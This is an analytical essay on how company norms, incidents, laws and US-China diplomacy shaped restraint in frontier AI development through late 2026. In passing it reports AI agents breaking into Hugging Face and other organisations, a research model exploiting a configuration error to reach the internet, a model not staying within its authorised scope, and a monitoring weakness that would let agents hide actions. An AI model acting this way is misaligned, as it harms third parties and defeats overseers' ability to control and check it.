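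Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies over several simulated years. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 sessions and reported that AI races were destabilising and that players often made international agreements, but these proved fragile. The game may be useful practice for officials, but the review is weak evidence because it had no comparison group, it relies on the facilitators' experience, and the game's designers built their own ideas about AI races into the rules.

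Brad LeVeck and colleagues (2014) had 102 policy and business leaders, with an average of 21 years' experience, play a game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The leaders rejected low offers more often than students and the general public did, and the most experienced tended to demand more. The race models assume that a country will accept any share of the benefits that leaves it better off than racing would. If the people negotiating an AI treaty behave like these leaders, the trailing country may refuse a share it considers unfair, even if refusing leaves it worse off.

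## Company norms and domestic politics since 2023

Unlike volunteers in a game, the executives and officials who have made decisions about frontier AI since 2023 had a lot to lose, but each of their decisions has several possible causes. A decision is good evidence that norms matter if the company gave something up and no law, customer or recent accident already gave it a reason to do so, but few decisions meet that standard.

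In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Thousands of people signed it, including well-known researchers, but no leading developer agreed to pause. The letter came from outside the companies, with no accident or imminent law to add pressure, and it apparently had little effect on training.

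### A pledge that competition weakened

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to stop training if its AI reached a certain threshold and it couldn't be certain the AI would be safe. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor reports that the new policy allows more flexible responses, and that a board member described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast". An executive told TIME magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. This is close to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead.

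Frontier developers rarely admit so openly that competition changed a safety rule. The best rival explanation is that the rule was badly designed. An all-or-nothing trigger works only if researchers can tell when a model has crossed the threshold and whether its safeguards are adequate, and they can't yet measure either very well. That is a good reason to rewrite the trigger, but it doesn't explain why a pause should depend on how far behind competitors are. The lack of AI law probably contributed too, since the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' help.

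Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026) notes that people once saw Anthropic as the most safety-conscious developer. If competition could weaken Anthropic's pledge, it could presumably weaken any developer's. But it's unclear how much the pledge had achieved. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic never stopped a training run because of it, and nine months after dropping it, the company voluntarily delayed its next model. The pledge might still have been valuable in an emergency that never came, when stopping would have set the company back far more than a few weeks.

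Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply chain risk. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people at the two companies urged them to resist similar pressure. Meanwhile, both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had turned down.

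Of the decisions here, this refusal comes closest to being good evidence for norms, because a powerful customer was pushing the other way and the refusal hurt the company immediately. Anthropic may have expected to improve its reputation among recruits and other customers, but provoking the Pentagon was a risky way to do that. The episode also suggests that such norms have limited reach, since many of the rivals' staff shared Anthropic's view but their managers apparently saw a business opportunity.

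### The pauses of 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI supported them and placed the need for slower progress "at some point in the future".

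The statement shows that many people inside these companies were willing to support restraint publicly, but it probably didn't cause OpenAI's first pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on 30 July that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes a two-week pause in training models for release and says it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

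OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, repaired the weaknesses they found, and resumed on 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

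Incidents explain the timing of these pauses better than norms do. The researchers who wanted a pause in 2023 had no incident to cite, and neither did anyone at Anthropic who wanted to keep its pledge in February 2026. But incidents alone weren't enough, since OpenAI had kept testing after its earlier warnings. By the time it paused, its agents had harmed another company and the intrusion was public. Shame or fear of lawsuits could explain why OpenAI paused then and not earlier.

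AI companies faced real legal risk. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of them might sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, is also investigating several AI companies. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. Norms affect liability because American courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, so when one developer starts monitoring its agents closely, a rival that doesn't becomes easier to sue.

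The risk of losing customers is an even simpler rival explanation for OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Businesses give AI agents access to their files and accounts, so an agent that exceeds its authority is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI would have had this reason not to release it even if nobody at the company had cared about safety.

The September pause also depended on OpenAI's own judgement that its repairs were good enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

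### Amodei's essays and Anthropic's interests

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a general slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he was convinced because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones, but he argues that an extra year or two of safety work now could greatly reduce the risk.

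Amodei proposes that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that developers in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The evaluators come first because no company can rely on a rival's promise to slow down unless somebody checks it. Banks already have a similar arrangement, in which government supervisors sometimes work among their staff. Amodei wants companies to start without waiting for legislation, which he says "can take time", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

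*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, describes how a norm might spread between competitors. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, and it would make recruitment one of the easiest ways to change the context. But the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and his company benefits from the story. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that candidates name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which gives its rivals a false idea of what attracts people.

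Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top" and concedes that it works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the whole field. That is a serious drawback. The safety gains Anthropic inspires have to be weighed against the pressure its models put on everyone else, and nobody has measured either.

His September essay did quickly prompt one similar promise. Altman agreed with the general aim and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

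Sceptics attributed the essay to Anthropic's self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader has an interest in slowing everyone down and loses little by waiting, like the leading state in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions people who read the essay as marketing for the share sale, though he takes Amodei at his word.

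Self-interest explains the proposals for other companies fairly well, but it explains less of what Anthropic did alone, which included delaying the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei saying that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and to improve its alignment work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be giving up almost half its lead.

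The delay may have cost less than that. Anthropic still had new products to sell. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news article, notes that the company released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in the same month. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading in a newly listed company proves little, but investors evidently didn't panic. Outsiders also can't tell whether the training run would really have started in November, though evaluators working inside the company might be able to.

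Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei's proposed law would require 60 to 90 days. If a company trained a new frontier model every 12 weeks and stopped all research during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by a sixth, and a 90-day wait would more than double it. In practice the effect would be smaller, because staff could keep using the previous model. The gap between the two figures is a fair indication of how much Anthropic thinks it can restrain itself while its competitors are not required to do the same.

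### Why AI laws moved in different directions

Companies may also hold back because they expect regulation, but how much regulation they should expect depends on politics. Every legislature faced the same incidents in summer 2026, but that year's legal changes went in opposite directions.

On 27 July, six days after OpenAI's disclosure, the European Union postponed part of its AI Act. Duties on high-risk AI systems, which include many that help decide who gets a job or a loan, had been set to start in August 2026. They will now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same measure banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

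When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it correctly said that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. But the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause that July, and legislators could have responded to the late standards with provisional guidance instead. Separate duties on developers of general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, so the postponement shouldn't be read as a judgment on frontier AI. It does show that a law can be weakened after it passes, even in a month of alarming news.

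California is a closer comparison because the same governor considered two bills a year apart. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Many technology companies and investors had fought the earlier bill. Newsom objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. SB 53 also applies to large models, so that objection can't fully explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. The lighter duties in SB 53 probably mattered more.

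Similarly, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor negotiated a milder version before signing it. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Even if a law survives, its effect depends on the attitude of the companies it covers, which is Baum's argument about rules and acceptance. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own scaling policy alongside it, in effect as the one "for real". If a company that supports regulation does this, a company that dislikes regulation could easily write a plan that satisfies the law without changing what it does.

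The US government has influenced developers without any new AI law. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. When the government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, Anthropic offered to let federal authorities test future models before release. Fortune (2026) interprets this as an attempt to avoid more delays. Rival explanations are weak in this case, since Anthropic made the offer within weeks of the order, because officials had shown that they could stop it from selling a product.

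Officials then chose not to use their advantage. In June, President Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before release. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the accord as a move in the other direction. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to review the audits. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Nobody can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding".

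The Accord probably added little to what Anthropic had already promised, but it may have committed Meta, Nvidia and xAI to more than they would have offered otherwise. It could also help the companies by making a law look unnecessary, though the evidence that they signed for this reason is mixed, since Amodei asked for binding rules two months after signing. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, suspects instead that big companies will use safety concerns to obtain rules that keep smaller competitors out.

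Amodei's November proposals would give the government authority to block unsafe models. He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with it. The proposals have a better chance in Congress than they would have had before, because Democrats take control in January 2027. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that two progressive members, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, already have a bill to ban superintelligence outright. Expected regulation could therefore reasonably explain some of what Anthropic did in November. It explains OpenAI's pause less well, because that came in July, when the election was more than three months away and the administration opposed new rules.

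### How the promises had fared by December 2026

Members of the administration's AI task force met the Accord's signatories on 3 December. The table shows the dates they agreed on (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026) alongside the other main promises.

| Promise | Made by | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators employee-like access | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Six METR staff started at Anthropic by 15 October; thezvi doubts that either company gives the full access it promised |
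| Resume training only with better safeguards | OpenAI | Resumed on 1 October after repairs, on its own judgement |
| Delay the next model's training by at least six weeks | Anthropic | Under way, with training planned for January |
| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Anthropic | Adopted as an experiment; no record yet |
| Form an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor | Six signatories of the Accord | Due by 31 December |
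| Adopt minimum internal standards; aim for a board committee to meet | Six signatories of the Accord | Due by 31 January 2027 |

The evaluators are the best reason for optimism in this list. Anthropic started to carry out its promise within five weeks, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says it is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the METR team has office space, company hardware and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. It can publish without the company's approval, apart from redactions to protect information such as customer data and some details of the models' design. This is much more access than METR had in its six days at OpenAI in August, even if thezvi is right that companies hold back valuable secrets.

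The Accord's promises are harder to judge, because a company could meet the December deadline in full by hiring a lenient auditor. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force, which would at least make it possible to punish a company that ignored it.

### Boards, trusts and who can overrule a chief executive

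Some developers have tried to build restraint into their ownership structure so that it doesn't depend on one executive's conscience. The best-known test came in November 2023, when the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, which had a duty to humanity rather than to investors, dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the main investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

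The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't make the dismissal last, because it needed the staff and Microsoft's support to run the company. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, which was part of the reason they wanted stability. The board may also have handled the dismissal badly. It gave almost no public explanation, and directors with documented evidence of a danger might have kept more staff on their side.

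OpenAI later planned to end the nonprofit's control but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. Under the arrangement that took effect that October, the nonprofit appoints the company's directors, and a safety committee can hold up releases. The two elected officials preserved this check on an AI company using general law, not AI law. But nearly the same people sat on both boards at the start, so one board was unlikely to overrule the other.

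Anthropic gives this role to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust elects a majority of the directors and can remove them. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust can't dismiss CEO Dario Amodei directly, so it would have to choose directors willing to do so. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can also block company decisions.

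*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) records that on 7 October the Trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-member board. The other three directors were Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is the company's president, and a representative of investors. The Trust's appointees therefore had no majority, and if the board had split evenly between the two groups, Amodei would have had the deciding vote as chief executive. The Trust's only publicly recorded actions appear to be appointing directors and new trustees, which don't show what it would do if Amodei wanted to release a model that the trustees considered dangerous.

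When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, its founders took further precautions against pressure from investors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. The company is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated benefit to humanity. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, and they are the people least likely to object if the company favors profit over that benefit.

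This arrangement would protect founders from impatient shareholders whether the founders were cautious or reckless. Their values are therefore unusually important, which is consistent with Baumann's argument about decision-makers, and the Trust is the main check on them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the share sale to put more pressure on the structure. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it loses billions of dollars. If they run out of patience, the Trust's survival may depend on an unpublished agreement that presumably lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust.

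## International diplomacy on AI since 2023

Amodei's plan for slowing AI ends with an understanding between democratic and authoritarian governments. When he published it, governments had been meeting for almost three years to discuss AI's dangers. They have signed many statements and created several organisations, but it's much harder to find anything a government or company did differently as a result.

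### Four summits

Britain invited the United States and China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, although some British politicians opposed inviting China. The table shows how the signatories and the agenda changed over the next three summits.

| Summit | Who signed the main statement | What companies promised | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | To let governments test models before release | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control |
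| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU at ministers' level, including the US; China attended but didn't sign | To publish safety frameworks with limits on acceptable risk | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India; the US and Britain refused | Nothing comparable on safety | Investment, jobs and wider access |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the US and China | To share data on how people use AI and test models in more languages | Investment, growth and wider access |

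At the Bletchley Park summit, the signatories agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced a safety institute, a government body that tests AI models. In April 2024 Politico reported that, despite a promise on testing, most leading developers still hadn't given the British institute access to models before release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had set up months before the summit, so some of this testing would probably have happened without the summit.

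The promises companies made in Seoul are easier to check because they had a deadline. Sixteen companies, and later 20, agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. Each framework was supposed to set out which risks the company would find intolerable and how it would avoid them. By March 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before Seoul, so the summit can't have caused those. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. The deadline is the most likely explanation, so this is some of the best evidence that a summit changed what companies did.

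Publishing a framework is much easier than following it. In Seoul, companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their limits. Anthropic's weakening of its pause pledge in February 2026 is hard to reconcile with that promise. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it had kept them. The commitments include no penalties and give nobody the job of judging whether a company has complied, so nobody could settle the dispute.

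The diplomatic agenda shifted away from safety before companies had much time to act on their frameworks. In Paris, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, and the US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the AI future. Britain said the final statement lacked practical detail on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its safety institute the AI Security Institute. The United States later dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute.

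The US administration had been in office for a month when it refused to sign the Paris declaration. It later signed the New Delhi declaration, which was voluntary and dealt mainly with spreading AI's benefits. Both decisions fit the administration's preference for growth over regulation, so the summits seem to have followed domestic politics more than they influenced it.

### The United Nations

The summits left out most countries at first, which is one reason many governments preferred to work through the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create two bodies. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who summarise research on AI every year without recommending policies. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and other groups. Its first session was scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York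 in 2027. Neither body deals with military AI.

The scientific panel could help governments agree on what the dangers are, as the research on CFCs did before the Montreal Protocol. But much of the information about frontier AI belongs to a few companies, and the panel has no power to demand it, whereas atmospheric scientists could measure ozone themselves. An international report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, already does similar work and has the same limitation.

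The United States has openly opposed a larger UN role. An American official told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government totally rejected centralised international control of AI. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. In Shenzhen that November, Trump repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

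A UN process can still be useful to countries that don't build frontier AI, because it gives them information and a place to raise complaints. But it seems unlikely to restrain companies based mainly in a country that rejects its authority.

### Unofficial talks between scientists

The main Track 2 talks on the risks of advanced AI are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. They bring together Western scientists such as Bengio and Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI systems, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Later meetings, in Venice and Shanghai, covered how countries could check that developers respected such limits.

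These statements show that leading scientists from both countries can agree on what to worry about, though the organisers presumably invited people who were already worried. It is less clear what officials did with the results. Yao was among the prominent figures behind the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched on the sidelines of the Paris summit as China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. This suggests that participants have a route into official discussions, but it doesn't show that the dialogues changed anyone's mind, since Yao was influential in China long before they began.

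Companies have held unofficial talks too. The Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023, with the knowledge of American, British and Chinese officials. As with the Pugwash conferences, it may take decades, and the opening of archives, to find out whether the officials used anything they learned from the talks.

### Official talks between the United States and China

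American and Chinese officials held their governments' first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. They issued no joint statement and didn't meet again under President Biden.

Six months later Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had already made this their policy in 2022, and American officials had been urging China and Russia to do the same. The idea may also have reached Beijing through unofficial talks, but the direct diplomatic pressure is enough to explain the agreement.

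Neither country had announced a plan to let AI launch nuclear weapons, so the statement may have ruled out something neither was going to do. The statement could matter more in future. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that the Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system, the "dead hand", and suggests that automation might appeal to a weaker nuclear state that is losing ground. A public promise would make automating launches more embarrassing, though nobody can verify what software runs in another country's command system.

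Official US-China talks on AI resumed in September 2026. China's Commerce Ministry told Global Times that the two sides had held a "first dialogue" on AI during trade negotiations in the United States (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), although they had already met in Geneva. On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump's preferred name for AI) and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

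The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), called the new AI channel the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and put its next meeting "in November". The difference in names is harmless, and both governments publicly committed to a date. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs, though the leaders also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises.

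It isn't clear whether the November meeting took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), a Chinese opinion article from 24 November, still described it as upcoming. Neither government appears to have published an account by early December. The two sides may have met quietly or postponed the meeting, and neither would be unusual for talks this new.

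### What an incident channel would need

The incident channel could be the most practical result of these talks, but it is still mostly a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

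The Hugging Face intrusion shows why domestic reporting has to come first. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents were responsible. If the platform had been Chinese, the US government could have warned Beijing only after OpenAI had worked out what had happened and told officials, even with a hotline and good relations between the two governments. California's SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents, but no federal law does.

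Triolo believes the channel could stay useful when relations are tense if both sides protect the sensitive information they exchange. But in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. China could also refuse to talk if an AI incident happened during a crisis over Taiwan, especially if Chinese officials suspected that the incident was an attack rather than an accident.

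The talks also depend on trade. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the economic negotiations, chaired the September dialogue. The AI talks therefore have two senior sponsors who meet often and have other reasons to keep talking. But the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapsed, the AI talks could easily stop too.

Bessent has described a wider agenda. In a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could reduce each country's fear that its rival's AI is less safe than its own, a fear that worsens the race in Tan's model. But sharing every test might help a rival improve its models, so officials would have to choose which ones to discuss.

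### Human control of military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both countries acted on this, it would go much further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

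However, VOA pointed out that no written statement from the meeting includes the agreement. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for both countries to keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Bessent may have described a real understanding that China preferred not to publish, or turned a general remark into a specific promise.

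Even a written version would leave open the main question, raised in Centrum.cz's Czech news article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, of whether a commander could satisfy the rule by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. A commander who approves hundreds of targets an hour on a machine's recommendation technically takes part in the decision, but may be no more able to supervise the machine than the operator in Uber's test car was. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations if nobody had defined which decisions humans must make.

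### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

People who doubt that diplomacy can achieve much often say that the United States and China are already racing to superintelligence. Most of the evidence that the United States is racing is public. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The administration's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins.

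Evidence that Beijing shares this aim is weaker. In 2017 the Chinese government said it wanted the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, a much broader goal than reaching superintelligence first. In September 2025 the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, said it was working towards superintelligence, and the founder of DeepSeek has described AGI as his company's goal, but these companies' ambitions are not necessarily government policy. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

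Official Chinese plans put more emphasis on using AI throughout the economy. The "AI Plus" policy, published in August 2025, set a target of over 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power within a few years might care less about adoption and more about a few huge training runs. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

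Chip sales can support either view. Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can get through approved licences. This looks odd for a country in a desperate race, since even an imperfect chip would help. Bessent attributes the low orders to China's effort to develop its own chips, which he thinks are many years behind, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Refusing foreign chips now to become independent later would make much more sense in a long competition than in a short race.

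On balance, the public record supports Rendall and colleagues' cautious conclusion. But the record can't rule out a secret programme, and Chinese policy could change quickly if leaders became convinced that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

### Whether the story creates the race

Some researchers think talk of a race is helping to start one. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a country can influence whether its rival races, so it is a mistake to treat the rival's decision as fixed. They model racing advocates' reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The first two rows of the table show the payoffs they give for one country. The third row is an invented alternative in which racing is dangerous even for the winner.

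| Choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, in the prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 2 |
| Race, if racing is more dangerous | 2.5 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, what a country believes about its rival makes no difference, because racing gives it a better result whatever the rival does. In the more dangerous version of the game, a country should hold back if it thinks the rival is more than 67 percent likely to do so. Suppose its leaders put the chance at 75 percent, and speeches about a race then persuade them that it is only 60 percent. They would start racing, and their rival would have good reason to follow. Talk of a race can therefore start one only if each country would prefer to hold back as long as the other did too, which people who favour racing deny.

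The story is also useful to companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has argued against some regulations, such as rules on copyrighted material, by warning that they would help China. This is a reason to be suspicious of the claim, though it may still be true.

Nobody has measured how much the story speeds up AI development. American companies compete intensely with one another for customers and researchers, and would do so even if China had no AI industry. The story's clearest influence may be on government, where it makes safety rules seem to help a rival. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

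### Whether a lead is safer than an agreement

The case for keeping an American lead in AI begins with the difficulty of verifying an agreement to slow down. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race, concede that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are often inaccurate. If the United States slowed down and China secretly didn't, an authoritarian government might gain a decisive military advantage. A secure lead would avoid this danger and give American developers time to be careful. Safety researchers would also have the most capable models to study.

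Bessent made a more immediate version of the argument after the Shenzhen meeting. According to United Daily News' *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識* (2026), he said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which are reportedly being used in cyberattacks. This is plausible for hacking, since a stronger model could find weaknesses before an attacker does. Staying ahead does nothing to prevent accidents caused by American models, however, and the models that escaped their tests in 2026 were American.

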